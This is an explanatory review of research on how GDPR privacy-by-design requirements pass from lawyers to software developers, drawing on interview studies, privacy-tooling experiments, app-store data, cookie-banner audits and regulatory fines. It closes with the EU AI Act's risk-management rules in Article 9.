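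Waldman studied whether privacy requirements reached the people who design products. In 2016 and 2017 he interviewed almost 80 of them, along with 14 lawyers at private firms, and based his article on the interviews with 40 technologists and lawyers from the technology sector. Many engineers had never heard of a privacy checklist or assessment at their company, and several had never met a privacy specialist there. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined, in one case during a five-minute talk. When a privacy question came up later, engineers usually settled it themselves.

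Privacy also had to compete with other work. At start-ups, a privacy problem went into the same queue as every other engineering task, and engineers put speed and functionality first. One programmer said of privacy, "It wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done." Google had a privacy team, but former employees said it reviewed designs near the end of the process and mainly asked whether anyone could hack them.

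The lawyers seldom looked for problems. In-house lawyers told Waldman that they were available but let designers come to them, while outside lawyers rarely spoke to engineers. The developers in the programming experiment also had to approach the expert themselves.

Both accounts can be accurate, because a chief privacy officer can describe the arrangements a company has set up, while an engineer can describe which of them reached the design meeting. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation as leaders, so the officers' companies were probably better than average. Waldman found about a third of the interviewees through other interviewees and warned that they did not represent all designers. Still, engineers know better than privacy officers whether a privacy specialist came to their meetings, though they may not know about decisions made above them, such as a manager's choice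 to drop a feature after the privacy officer objected.

Waldman told the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, that even companies doing good work on privacy did not always get it into design meetings. Many had suitable policies and checklists, which some followed and others ignored. He said the biggest difference was how strongly the company backed them.

### Companies under strong regulatory orders

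Pressure from a regulator seems to have produced some of that backing. Many of the designers committed to privacy told Waldman about the effect of a consent decree, a settlement in which a company accepts specific obligations. One engineer said colleagues remembered working under one and nobody wanted to be responsible for another. Employees of companies under strong orders could explain how they built privacy into their products in much more detail than employees of companies that had only paid a fine or hired one or two people.

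However, an order did not guarantee this result. Google and Facebook were both under orders from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and Waldman thought neither had a particularly good reputation for privacy. He concluded that orders work better when they demand specific organisational changes and when executives commit to those changes.

This is plausible, but readers cannot check it by comparing the strong orders with Google's or Facebook's, because Waldman did not name the companies under the strong orders, to protect the interviewees. Executives who already cared about privacy may also deserve some of the credit. An engineer who can describe privacy measures well has not necessarily built them.

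A former general counsel of a New York technology company said that lawyers and executives used the low risk of enforcement as a reason not to press engineers for design changes.

### What is a "technical measure"?

When a policy does reach a product team, someone has to decide what it requires. The GDPR calls for appropriate "technical measures" without listing them in full. For *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2022), Klymenko, Kosenkov and colleagues asked 16 privacy professionals what they understood by the term. Seven had technical jobs, seven had legal or compliance jobs, and two worked across both.

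Their answers differed widely. Some counted anything that reduces the organisation's privacy risk as a technical measure, even procedures that involve no technology. Others named particular technologies, such as encryption, anonymisation or software that detects intruders. Others started with the flow of data, asking what data the company holds and what it does with it.

These interpretations can lead to different software. Suppose a company must delete customer records after twelve months. A specialist who focuses on risk might start with health records and leave less sensitive ones for later. One who focuses on specific technologies might encrypt the old records and consider the job done. One who traces the data would look for every copy, including those in spreadsheets and backups.

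Klymenko and colleagues were surprised that the legal interviewees tended to name specific technologies, especially those in the text of the GDPR, while the technical interviewees talked more about how vague the term was. One architect brought up differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, but could not tell whether using it would help the company demonstrate compliance. The engineers knew of more advanced technologies than those the law mentions, but neither group could easily say which technologies would satisfy the law.

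Engineers and lawyers also had few chances to work this out together. The rarest kind of contact that Klymenko and colleagues found was between engineers below management level and legal staff other than the data protection officer, who oversees a company's compliance with the GDPR. At one company, the head of the technical department relayed the engineers' questions to the lawyers. Many interviewees wanted more or better contact, but one privacy engineer flatly disagreed, saying that lawyers would not know how to do an engineer's job.

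Even so small a study shows that experienced specialists disagreed about a central term of the GDPR four years after it began to apply.

### From the expert to the developer

Before their programming experiment, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed developers and privacy experts. These interviewees often mentioned team leaders, product owners and project managers who carried messages between them, so the researchers added these "team coordinators" as a third group. Each of the three groups had ten people, and the interviewees came from 16 countries in total.

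All ten coordinators passed privacy requirements from experts to developers. Nineteen of the 20 developers and experts said they often had no direct contact with the other group. The coordinators thus greatly influenced what the developers learned, although their background was in software development, not data protection law.

Communication most often went one way. A company hired an outside expert to write the requirements, and the expert was not available afterwards, so the team had to answer its own questions. In other companies, developers could comment on the requirements document and wait for a reply, and some teams discussed the product with the experts in meetings. Cost partly explains why not all companies had such discussions. One legal adviser said that clients with small budgets found long discussions with privacy professionals expensive.

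Horstmann and colleagues showed the participants sample requirements and asked how they would handle them. One called for access control on a database. Six of the ten coordinators did not understand what the team was supposed to build, and seven developers wanted a clearer definition. They needed to know which users could see the data, what each user could do with it, and whether the restriction covered the whole table or only part of it.

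A limit on how long to keep data caused less trouble. Several developers suggested a script that deletes old records automatically, but one coordinator raised the problem of backups, which the researchers later included in their account-deletion task.

Another sample requirement prohibited using collected data for advertising. Seven developers did not expect to receive one like this because they had no control over advertising. This suggests a particular difficulty with purpose limitation. A company can send a deletion rule to the team that runs the database, but a rule about what the company may do with data can concern several departments, and each may assume another is handling it.

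Developers asked for concrete steps like those they knew from security work, but the experts often lacked the technical knowledge to provide them. For example, one coordinator had to let customers download invoices that also contained data about the company's employees. The information was spread across an archive, a business management system and Excel files. The coordinator complained that such instructions were often "just a wish", and was still discussing this one with the privacy officer when interviewed. To write a usable requirement, somebody had to know where the data was and which parts of it customers could see.

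Resentment made these conversations harder. Six of the ten experts said that developers saw them as a disruption, and one described being treated as "the enemy". Six developers complained that their companies did not make privacy a priority.

### Who checked the result?

A good check of the finished software could catch a misunderstanding from any earlier step, but Horstmann and colleagues found that such checks were not standard practice. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the software met the requirements, and five of these said they lacked the technical skills to check. Five experts said there was no verification process. One said a requirement is "normally just sent out and then that's it". A developer who had worked for large organisations had never seen one formally assess a finished system against its original privacy requirements.

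Three coordinators and a developer described testing their systems by creating dummy accounts with different access rights and checking what each account could open. This tests the running system, and any team can do it with little effort. However, the people who write such a test have usually interpreted the requirement the same way as the people who wrote the code. If they all believe that support staff may see medical notes, the test will pass even though the privacy expert meant to forbid it. To catch this, the expert has to approve the test cases. This does not require reading any code, only confirming, for instance, that a support account should see a patient's appointment but not the diagnosis.

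The study may exaggerate how bad communication is inside companies, because Horstmann and colleagues recruited all their interviewees through the freelance website Upwork. Part-time and freelance developers complained about missing context more often than full-time employees did. The interviewees also described different projects, so the researchers could not follow one requirement from the expert who wrote it to the developer who received it.

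### Software without a legal department

Open-source developers publish code that anyone may reuse, generally under a licence that disclaims legal responsibility. Many of them have no privacy expert to consult, yet companies rely heavily on their work. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey by the software company Synopsys, which found open-source code in 96 per cent of about 1,700 codebases. On average, three quarters of the code was open source.

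Franke and colleagues surveyed 56 open-source developers. They rarely consulted legal teams, and those who did often found that it delayed development. They mostly used improvised methods to decide whether their software complied with the GDPR, such as assessing it themselves or looking for advice online. They generally viewed the GDPR negatively and complained about the cost and time of implementing it.

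The researchers also analysed 31,462 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before accepting them. Half came from a search for "GDPR" and the other half were a random sample for comparison. The GDPR-related changes involved significantly more coding and reviewing. This fits the developers' complaints but does not prove that the law caused the extra work. A change that mentions the GDPR may affect user accounts or databases, which are laborious to alter for any reason. The search also missed privacy improvements that did not mention the GDPR.

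The survey has limits too. Only 14 of the 333 developers the researchers contacted directly took part, and the other 42 respondents came through Twitter and Reddit.

A company that reuses open-source code, like the clinic that buys appointment software, is responsible under Article 25 for design choices that other people made. For example, it might build its customer database with a package that marks records as deleted but keeps them in storage. The people who wrote the package may never have discussed storage limits with a lawyer, and the company's developers may never have read that part of the code.

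### Symbolic compliance

A company can signal compliance by adopting the correct policies and procedures and appointing the right officers, without changing how its software behaves. Scholars call this symbolic compliance.

The idea comes from the American sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, created equal-opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these arrangements to other employers as the proper way to comply. In time, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without examining whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes partly from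 the organisations it regulates.

Edelman thought some such arrangements had substance. For example, a complaint procedure can protect employees if the people who run it are independent and act on what they hear. But a judge who reads only the written procedure cannot tell whether they do.

Waldman later applied the theory to privacy law, where the arrangements include privacy policies, impact assessments, training programmes and privacy offices. A vague duty to take "appropriate" measures lets a company treat these as compliance. If a regulator asks only for the impact assessment and accepts it as proof of compliance, companies learn that they need to produce only the assessment, whether or not it changes the product.

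Bamberger and Mulligan had been more hopeful about the same vagueness, because they thought some ambiguity in American law had left privacy officers free to use their judgement and go beyond the legal minimum. Either effect is possible, probably depending on who interprets the law and whether anyone inspects the result. A strong privacy officer can interpret "appropriate" generously, but a weak one may only be able to complete the forms. One former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes", so the team could go ahead. That sounds like symbolic compliance, but the privacy team may have examined the design properly and found nothing wrong, and somebody would have to examine the product to find out.

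### How privacy policies and software drift apart

Researchers can compare the promises in a company's privacy policy with what its software does. Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026) report in *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?* that nearly all the studies that did so found mismatches. To learn how the mismatches arise, they interviewed 15 developers in Germany, the United Kingdom, Portugal, Italy and Poland who worked on software with a privacy policy.

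A privacy policy and the code can stop matching when either one changes. The policy may need updating if a developer adds a payment service that receives customers' names, and the code has to change if the lawyers promise to keep data for a shorter time. The developers said that, to keep the two consistent, they told lawyers about new tools, documented where data went and broke legal requirements down into programming tasks. One team wrote a glossary with its compliance staff to explain terms such as encryption.

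Much of this depended on individual initiative. Saha and colleagues found no structured mechanism for keeping a policy accurate once it was published, so changes to the software often reached the policy only if a developer spoke up or an audit took place. A senior developer at a large German property company described how a feature request passed from management through middle management to the developers, who then had to take the privacy question back up to the legal department. If they had not, the feature would probably have gone online with the problem in it. Legal review was useful when it happened, because the department sometimes rejected tools in which the developers had seen nothing wrong.

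The developers also described conditions that Saha and colleagues group under symbolic compliance. Some employers put business interests before privacy, left teams without enough time or expertise, or made it tedious to report a problem. A developer at a large British media company thought the lawyers and the privacy team mainly wanted to protect the business from criticism. Others said their legal teams deliberately kept policies broad, which makes them harder to contradict but less informative.

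Symbolic compliance describes some of these cases better than others. A legal team that polishes the policy without asking what the software does is practising it. A start-up that cannot afford a privacy specialist may be failing to comply without pretending otherwise. Developers can also contribute to the gap. One described agreeing with compliance staff to relax some documentation and skip a full test of the app before releasing small fixes. That may be a sensible way to repair a security flaw quickly, but someone still has to notice when a small fix changes what data the app collects.

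Saha and colleagues heard only the developers' side. The lawyers might have given other reasons for the broad wording, such as not wanting to rewrite the policy after every update.

### Code from third parties

Many mismatches involve components from other companies. The developers of a running app might add a software development kit, a package of ready-made code, so that an analytics company can count their users. The kit may also collect each user's location and send it to the analytics company. A colleague who reviews only the app's own code will not see this, and the team may not know that the privacy policy has become false. The app's twelve-month deletion job will also not delete the analytics company's copy.

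Earlier studies that Saha and colleagues review found that mismatches in mobile apps often came from such kits, and other researchers found websites that sent data to third parties without disclosing it. Much of this evidence comes from automated analysis of software, so it does not depend on what developers remember or choose to tell an interviewer.

Some of the 15 developers asked the legal department to assess an outside tool before they used it, and one team used ChatGPT to summarise a tool's privacy policy and look for problems. These checks can show what a supplier says it does, but not whether the component does it or will still do it after the next update. One privacy officer told Horstmann and colleagues that once a company gives a third party the keys, "all bets might be off". To find out what a component sends, a team can record the app's network traffic during a test and repeat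 the test after each update.

### Where the losses occurred

A requirement can fail at any of these five points, listed roughly in the order in which it meets them:

1. Meaning: specialists disagree about what the law requires. The 16 professionals interviewed by Klymenko and colleagues understood "technical measures" as risk reduction, as particular technologies or as control over data flows.
2. Hand-over: the developer receives an instruction that is too vague to implement and has nobody to ask. Six of the ten coordinators whom Horstmann and colleagues interviewed could not tell what an access-control requirement meant.
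3. Priority: the team understands the requirement but does other work first. Waldman heard this from engineers at start-ups and larger companies, and Saha and colleagues heard similar complaints in Europe.
4. Third-party code: a component handles data in ways that the team did not write and may not know about. The automated studies of apps and websites give the most direct evidence of this.
5. Verification: nobody compares the finished system with the original requirement. Five of the ten privacy experts in the interviews by Horstmann and colleagues said there was no process for doing so.

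## Which people, tools and penalties helped privacy requirements reach the code?

App-store rules have the best evidence of changing finished software. Plug-ins for programming editors helped developers in small studies. Cookie banners improved most in countries with active regulators. Specialists inside companies probably helped too, but nearly all the evidence comes from the specialists themselves. Ready-made software for consent banners spread to a great many websites, often with a non-compliant design.

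All of these are intermediaries, meaning people, tools or institutions that carry a requirement from the law to the developer. The team coordinators who relayed lawyers' instructions were also intermediaries, but they could pass on only what they understood. Another was the expert whom developers could message during the programming experiment, who could answer only the questions they asked. An intermediary that inspects the code, or can stop a release, depends less on how well someone understands the lawyers or on whether developers ask questions.

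### Privacy champions

A privacy champion is a member of a software team who promotes privacy among colleagues, with or without a formal title. For *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 champions, whom they found mainly by asking people in the industry for nominations.

Ten of the 12 champions saw design and code reviews as good opportunities to promote privacy. In a design review, colleagues discuss a plan before anyone writes the program, and in a code review they read the code before the company uses it. At a design review for the running app, a champion could ask why users' contacts have to leave the phone. One champion preferred asking open questions, such as what user data passes through a service and what someone could learn from it, to using a checklist. Another said that teams never adopt a more private design once a feature is finished,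 because by then they have moved on.

The champions rated reviews and practical training above general awareness courses. One noticed that colleagues were more receptive to advice about a dataset when they were about to use it. Another thought a new employee's first days were the wrong time for a privacy checklist, although that was the only time some engineers Waldman interviewed had heard about privacy at work.

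Champions also made requirements more concrete. One mapped how data moved through a system and gave the engineers specific requirements, which they appreciated. Another saw engineers review a storage plan, notice that it involved sensitive data and decide to build the feature with public data instead. Others supplied code libraries that protect privacy by default, which gave developers fewer ways to make mistakes.

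Eleven champions had met indifference or hostility, and nine said privacy competed with other priorities, such as performance and deadlines. Eight complained that privacy was hard to measure. One team could not decide whether a group of similar users needed three people or a hundred before its members counted as anonymous. Most of the automated checks champions mentioned looked for security flaws.

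They disagreed about whether developers should be forced to do privacy work. Some thought developers would do the extra work only if senior managers enforced it, while others thought mandatory procedures turn into box-ticking when nobody explains the reasons for them. One warned that teams who fear punishment start hiding problems from the privacy staff.

Tahaei and colleagues asked champions what worked but did not compare the products of teams with and without a champion. The preference for reviews is still plausible, because a reviewer raises the question without waiting for the developer to ask.

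A company that relies on volunteers may also give them little career incentive to promote privacy. One champion, who had left an earlier employer over a project's treatment of privacy, said the work was not part of the job and did little for career advancement.

### Privacy engineers

Some companies employ privacy engineers to do this work. For *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession*, Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people in the United States who considered themselves privacy engineers. Half of them worked for organisations with at least 100,000 employees.

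Most of the privacy engineers interviewed translated laws into technical requirements, reviewed planned products and advised the teams building them. One described examining a planned feature, identifying its privacy risks, working out how to reduce them, and then verifying that the team had done so. In Horstmann and colleagues' interviews, that verification was often missing. Privacy engineers may be better able to do it because they can read the code. Nearly all the engineers interviewed considered strong technical knowledge essential.

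Companies used the title "privacy engineer" for different jobs. Some privacy engineers wrote code and designed systems, while others mainly gave advice, and colleagues sometimes mistook them for security engineers. A product team that does not know what its privacy engineer does may not invite that person to design meetings.

The engineers also had to protect users' data at companies that wanted to collect more of it and release features quickly, which one engineer compared to "a political struggle". Nearly all said that their employers evaluated them informally, through conversations, colleagues' opinions or the absence of privacy incidents. But a year without an incident may result from good engineering or luck, so engineers who prevent a problem can find it hard to prove that they did.

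Privacy engineers in legal departments could easily invoke regulations but struggled to propose technical changes. Those in engineering departments had more influence on the design but more trouble getting the lawyers' approval. Samarin and colleagues interviewed the engineers but did not examine their products, so the findings can explain how a privacy engineer might help but not how much difference one makes.

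### Plug-ins that flag personal data

Programmers usually write code in an editor that underlines mistakes as they type, as a word processor underlines misspelt words. Li and colleagues (2018) built Coconut, a plug-in that does something similar for privacy in Android apps. When a developer writes code that obtains personal data, such as the user's location, Coconut underlines it in red until the developer adds a structured note on what the data is for and where it goes. The plug-in fills in parts of the note, marks contradictions between the note and the code, and suggests alternatives that use less data.

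The researchers tested the Coconut plug-in with 18 developers, who each had an hour to build a weather app. Nine used the plug-in and nine did not, and the researchers told both groups to take privacy into account. The app had to fetch the local weather, store the user's location for later analysis and show advertisements through a Google library, which can also collect the location.

Afterwards the researchers asked where the app sent the location data. Eight of the nine developers with Coconut answered correctly, compared with one of the nine without it. If the plug-in made no difference, a gap this wide would appear less than 1 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Two judges who did not know which group each privacy policy came from gave the policies from the Coconut group a median score of about 5.9 out of 10, compared with about 2.8 for the other group.

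The evidence that Coconut improved the code itself is weaker. An approximate location is enough for a weather forecast. Six of the nine developers with the plug-in used only an approximate location, compared with two of the nine without the plug-in. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

One participant's app was receiving location updates too slowly, so she switched to a more precise location setting, and the app happened to start working. The Coconut plug-in highlighted the new setting as a possible privacy problem. She investigated and found that the proper solution was to change how often the app requested updates. Without the highlight, she might have kept the more precise setting unnecessarily.

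Some participants ignored the warnings, and one did not trust the automatically completed notes without checking them. The test also favoured the plug-in, because the researchers had this weather app in mind when they chose which functions the plug-in would recognise. In an ordinary project, a developer will eventually use a library that the plug-in does not support.

Li, Cranor and colleagues (2024) tested Matcha, a later plug-in, on real apps. It helps developers complete the "data safety" label, a short public summary in Google's app store of the data an app collects and shares. Matcha searches the code for places where the app obtains or transmits personal data and prompts the developer to confirm or reject each one. It also recognises 58 common third-party code packages and adds what their makers say the packages collect.

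Twelve developers first completed Google's form for an app they had built, and then made a second label with Matcha. Eleven corrected errors, mostly omissions. Across the 12 apps, the number of data types declared rose from 52 to 92. Third-party code accounted for 78 per cent of the corrected errors. One developer had left out data collected by a Google service because it was "collected by a different platform". Another had assumed that an advertising library could not locate users because the app lacked location permission, but the library estimated their location from their internet address.

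Developers made more accurate labels with Matcha but took an average of 30 minutes, compared with about ten with Google's form. They all used Matcha second, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from practice. The researchers also had no independent record of what each app did, and relied on the developers to say which label was right.

A correct label is only part of privacy by design, because an app can declare that it uploads users' contacts and keep uploading them. Li and colleagues point out that an app with an honest label can look more intrusive than a competitor with an incomplete one. This gives developers a reason not to use a tool that helps them write accurate labels, unless the app store checks them.

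### App-store rules

An app store can refuse to distribute an app, so developers have a strong reason to follow its rules. In October 2018 Google limited access to call records and text messages to Android apps that needed it. The number of apps in its store with such access fell by 98 per cent in 2019, according to a Google figure reported in Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop in apps* (2020). There was no comparison group, but the restriction seems the most likely cause of such a steep fall so soon afterwards.

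This rule was easy to enforce because an Android app must declare which protected data it wants to access, and Google can read that declaration automatically. But such a declaration could not show whether a company later uses a customer's address for advertising.

Google also tried warnings without a ban, as described in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019). For each app, an algorithm used app descriptions and the browsing behaviour of the store's visitors to find up to 200 others with a similar purpose. If the app requested a permission that fewer than 1 per cent (later 3 per cent) of those apps requested, its developer received a warning in the store's test report. For example, the developer of a chess app that asked to read the user's calendar might learn that hardly any other chess apps did. Developers could ignore the warning, but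 Google noted in it that unnecessary permissions could make the app less visible in the store.

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59 per cent of these apps later dropped at least one permission. That figure overstates the effect of the warnings, because developers remove permissions for other reasons too. The researchers therefore looked at two other groups:

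| Group of apps | Dropped at least one permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, developer warned | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, developer not warned | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions | 9% | 0.3 |

Compared with the second group, which is the best comparison, the warning had an estimated effect of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is uncertain because Google did not choose at random whom to warn. The unwarned developers were those who did not receive the store's test reports, and developers who do receive them may update their apps more often and so have more chances to remove a permission.

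Developers who received warnings removed only 20 per cent of the permissions that Google had questioned, and most of the permissions they removed were ones the warnings had not mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning prompted developers to reconsider all their permissions. The researchers worked for Google, but they counted changes in the apps rather than relying on what developers said they did.

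The data safety label has been less successful. Google introduced it in 2022 and requires every developer to complete the form. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig, 2026) surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed online discussions involving 642 more. Fifteen of the 41 did not sort their app's data into Google's categories at all, which could mean that they guessed or ticked everything. An earlier study by members of the same team found that none of the store's 20 most downloaded apps filled in the label correctly. The form depends on developers' knowledge of their apps, which the Matcha study found was often incomplete.

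One developer in the survey tried to avoid the form by not collecting any data. The developer complained that this made the app worse for users, but not collecting data is also the data minimisation that privacy law requires.

App stores reach hobbyists and small firms that never speak to a lawyer. Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid (2023), in *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers*, found that platform requirements had prompted many of the privacy questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. But developers may mistake the platform's rules for the law. According to *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023), hobbyists often described a privacy policy as something the platform required, and no participant worried about the consequences of an inadequate one.

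Platforms also have their own commercial interests. In 2022, the settings page of Google's advertising service for apps preselected personalised advertisements, which use more data, and showed the alternative only after another click. In an experiment with 400 people who had developed mobile apps, Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid varied the description of the two choices. Participants chose personalised advertisements significantly less often when the description mentioned the consequences for users' privacy. Developers with income at stake, which the participants did not have, might respond less, but changing the description would take a platform almost no work.

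### Consent-banner software

Website owners can get a cookie banner from a consent management platform, a company that also records each visitor's choice and passes it on to advertisers. In principle, a platform that gets the banner's design right once can help thousands of websites meet privacy requirements.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites in September 2019 for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). All of the sites used one of the five leading consent-banner platforms, but only 11.8 per cent met minimum conditions that the researchers derived from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. When the researchers tested different banners on 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Website owners who earn money from advertising therefore had a reason to leave the button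 out.

These results do not show who was responsible, because the platforms let customers adjust the banner. A website owner can buy software that offers a "reject" button, then switch the button off. The supplier contributes to the problem by making this possible, and contributes more if the button is off by default.

A longer study also suggests that website owners' choices mattered more than the platforms'. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 websites in 30 European countries between 2018 and 2024. Compliance with the requirement for a "reject all" button rose from 2.94 to 30.66 per cent. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to website owners and little of it to the platforms, which hardly responded to regulators. Suppliers also differed widely, with a reject button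 on 55 per cent of pages using Cookiebot's banners but only 13 per cent of those using banners from Cookies Consent, another leading supplier.

*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the platforms' banners made visitors open a settings menu to refuse cookies, while more than 90 per cent of websites' own banners had a direct reject button. But this comparison covers only banners that the researchers' program managed to reject. It would leave out any of the websites' own banners that offered no way to refuse, so those banners were probably worse overall than the figure suggests.

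A consent banner can have the right buttons and still record the wrong choice. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 websites by Matte, Bielova and Santos, in which 12.3 per cent sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites further studies in which consent software registered agreement too early or after the visitor had withdrawn it. The trade body behind two common formats for privacy choices does not publish a reference implementation, so each supplier has to write its own. A lawyer who approves a picture of the banner will miss these errors, because finding them requires a tester to click "reject" and inspect the signal the website sends.

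### Building the rules into a company's infrastructure

A large company can also check data use centrally, in the systems that store and process its data. *How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale*, an August 2024 post on Meta's engineering blog, describes such a system. Meta had previously relied on access lists and on individual checks that developers wrote into their code. These were hard to maintain because data kept moving. For example, a program might lawfully read a protected table and copy its contents to another table without the same protection.

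The newer system attaches rules to the data and follows the data from one program to the next. In the case of the health app from the programming experiment, it would work roughly like this:

1. An engineer labels the patients' e-mail addresses as usable for appointments only.
2. When a program reads the addresses, the infrastructure applies the same restriction to whatever the program does with them.
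3. If the program tries to write them to a table for advertising, the infrastructure detects that the destination does not allow this.
4. At first it only records the violation, so that engineers can correct existing programs without breaking the product. Later it blocks the transfer.

This makes a ban on advertising use easier to apply across departments, because the advertising team's program would fail even if nobody on that team had heard of the rule.

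People still have to decide what each category of data is for and label it correctly, and the system cannot protect a table they miss. Few companies control their own databases and programming tools as fully as Meta does. The description comes from Meta itself, so it is reasonable evidence that such a system can be built, but not of how many forbidden uses it has stopped.

Meta has also automated the earlier step of deciding which rules a new product needs. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and other risks. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before release. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones.

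This may free experts from routine cases, but the result depends on the developers' answers. If they do not know that a library collects location data, they will leave it out of the questionnaire, as developers did on Google's form. A human reviewer might miss it too, but could ask to see the code.

### Fines and orders under Article 25

Several regulators have fined companies for breaking the GDPR's rule on data protection by design. Three cases concerned specific parts of a system:

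- **Deletion.** In October 2019 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million. The company kept tenants' records, including pay slips and bank statements, in an archive that had no way to remove data it no longer needed. The commissioner had told it to change the archive after an inspection in 2017, and found at a second inspection in 2019 that the problem remained.
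- **Search tools.** In November 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million. People had abused Facebook and Instagram features for finding friends by phone number to collect users' details on a huge scale. The commission found breaches of both the design and the default rules in Article 25 and ordered Meta to take specified corrective measures.
- **Default settings.** In September 2023 the same commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because accounts belonging to children had been public by default in the second half of 2020. It gave the company three months to bring its practices into compliance.

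These decisions turned "appropriate measures" into things a developer can build. An archive needs a delete function, a child's account should start as private, and the designers of a search tool have to consider what someone could do with millions of searches. Companies that read the decisions can apply the same lessons to their own products.

It is less clear whether the fines themselves changed the three systems. TikTok had made the accounts of users under 16 private in January 2021, before the Irish inquiry began, and Meta said it had closed the phone-number loophole during the period under investigation. Public criticism or the expectation of a fine may have produced those changes. In the Berlin case, a court halted the proceedings in 2021 over whether the authority could fine a company directly. In December 2023, more than six years after the first inspection, the EU's Court of Justice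 ruled that it could, provided the breach was intentional or negligent.

The clearest example of a penalty changing a design comes from the related rules on cookies. In December 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their cookie banners had an "accept" button but no "reject" button beside it. According to Dimova and colleagues, Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. Their study covered 30 countries and found higher compliance where regulators had taken stronger action and published clearer guidance.

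That correlation does not prove the regulators caused the improvement. Countries with active regulators may also have more privacy-conscious publishers, and one of the researchers works for the CNIL. Their program also captured only about half of the banners that people found by hand, although this matters less for the trend than for the level in any one year. Still, the pattern in the archived websites agrees with Waldman's finding, from interviews, that engineers at firms under strong regulatory orders could describe their privacy measures in more detail.

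### Which evidence is strongest?

The evidence for the first three intermediaries in this ranking includes measured effects, while the last two are supported only by what people or companies reported about their own work.

| Rank | Intermediary | Evidence that it helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | App-store rules and warnings | Measured changes in thousands of published apps | Google's own data, without random groups |
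| 2 | Editor plug-ins | Two studies with 30 developers in total, one with a control group | Small samples, and researchers testing their own tools |
| 3 | Regulators' guidance and penalties | Measured changes in cookie banners over six years | Correlation only, and no comparable measurements for Article 25 |
| 4 | Privacy champions and engineers | Self-report in 39 interviews | No comparison with teams that lack them |
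| 5 | Enforcement in the infrastructure | One company's account of its own system | No outside measurement of its effect |

Consent-banner software is not in the table because, although researchers have measured it extensively, they mostly found that it failed to improve compliance.

The order of second and third place is debatable. The Coconut experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled who used the plug-in, but the banner study covers real websites under commercial pressure. A reader who cares more about what happens outside the laboratory could reasonably rank regulators second.

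The ranking also favours measures whose effects are easy to count. A researcher outside a company can count permissions or reject buttons, but not the times a champion persuaded a team to drop a feature that would have collected too much data. The table may therefore understate the importance of champions and privacy engineers, particularly for purpose limitation, where a breach often leaves no trace in the app or on the website.

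## What do the EU's AI rules ask engineers to build, and how exact are they?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a process that finds and reduces risks, an automatic log, and controls that let a person understand, correct and stop the system. It describes fairly well what these must make possible, but it rarely gives a number or a format. An engineer could start building a log or an override button now, but would still have to ask somebody how many wrong decisions are acceptable. European standards bodies are writing documents to answer such questions, but most of the documents are late.

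The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties but did not reword the articles discussed here. It also makes exceptions possible for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where such a law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not apply. The regulation also moved machinery under its own EU law, which will receive matching requirements for AI.

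### Article 9: finding and reducing risks

In the amended text on the European Commission's website, Article 9 describes a cycle that the provider repeats throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
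4. Adopt measures against the risks.

In the first step, a company that sells a credit-scoring system to banks might notice that the model gives low scores to self-employed people because their income varies from month to month. In the second, it might foresee that a bank will use a score meant for small loans to decide on mortgages. In the third, it might learn from complaints that the model does badly in a region where few of the borrowers in the training data lived.

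The cycle covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The article is also unclear about whether the provider must take measures against misuse. Its fourth step calls for measures against the risks found in the first step, which concerns only intended use. But a later paragraph on choosing measures refers to risks from the whole cycle, including misuse, so a cautious provider will address misuse too.

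The order of the measures is clearer. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't remove. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So the credit-scoring company can't just use the manual to warn banks about self-employed applicants if it could feasibly correct the model. An earlier version of the Act would have gone further and required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

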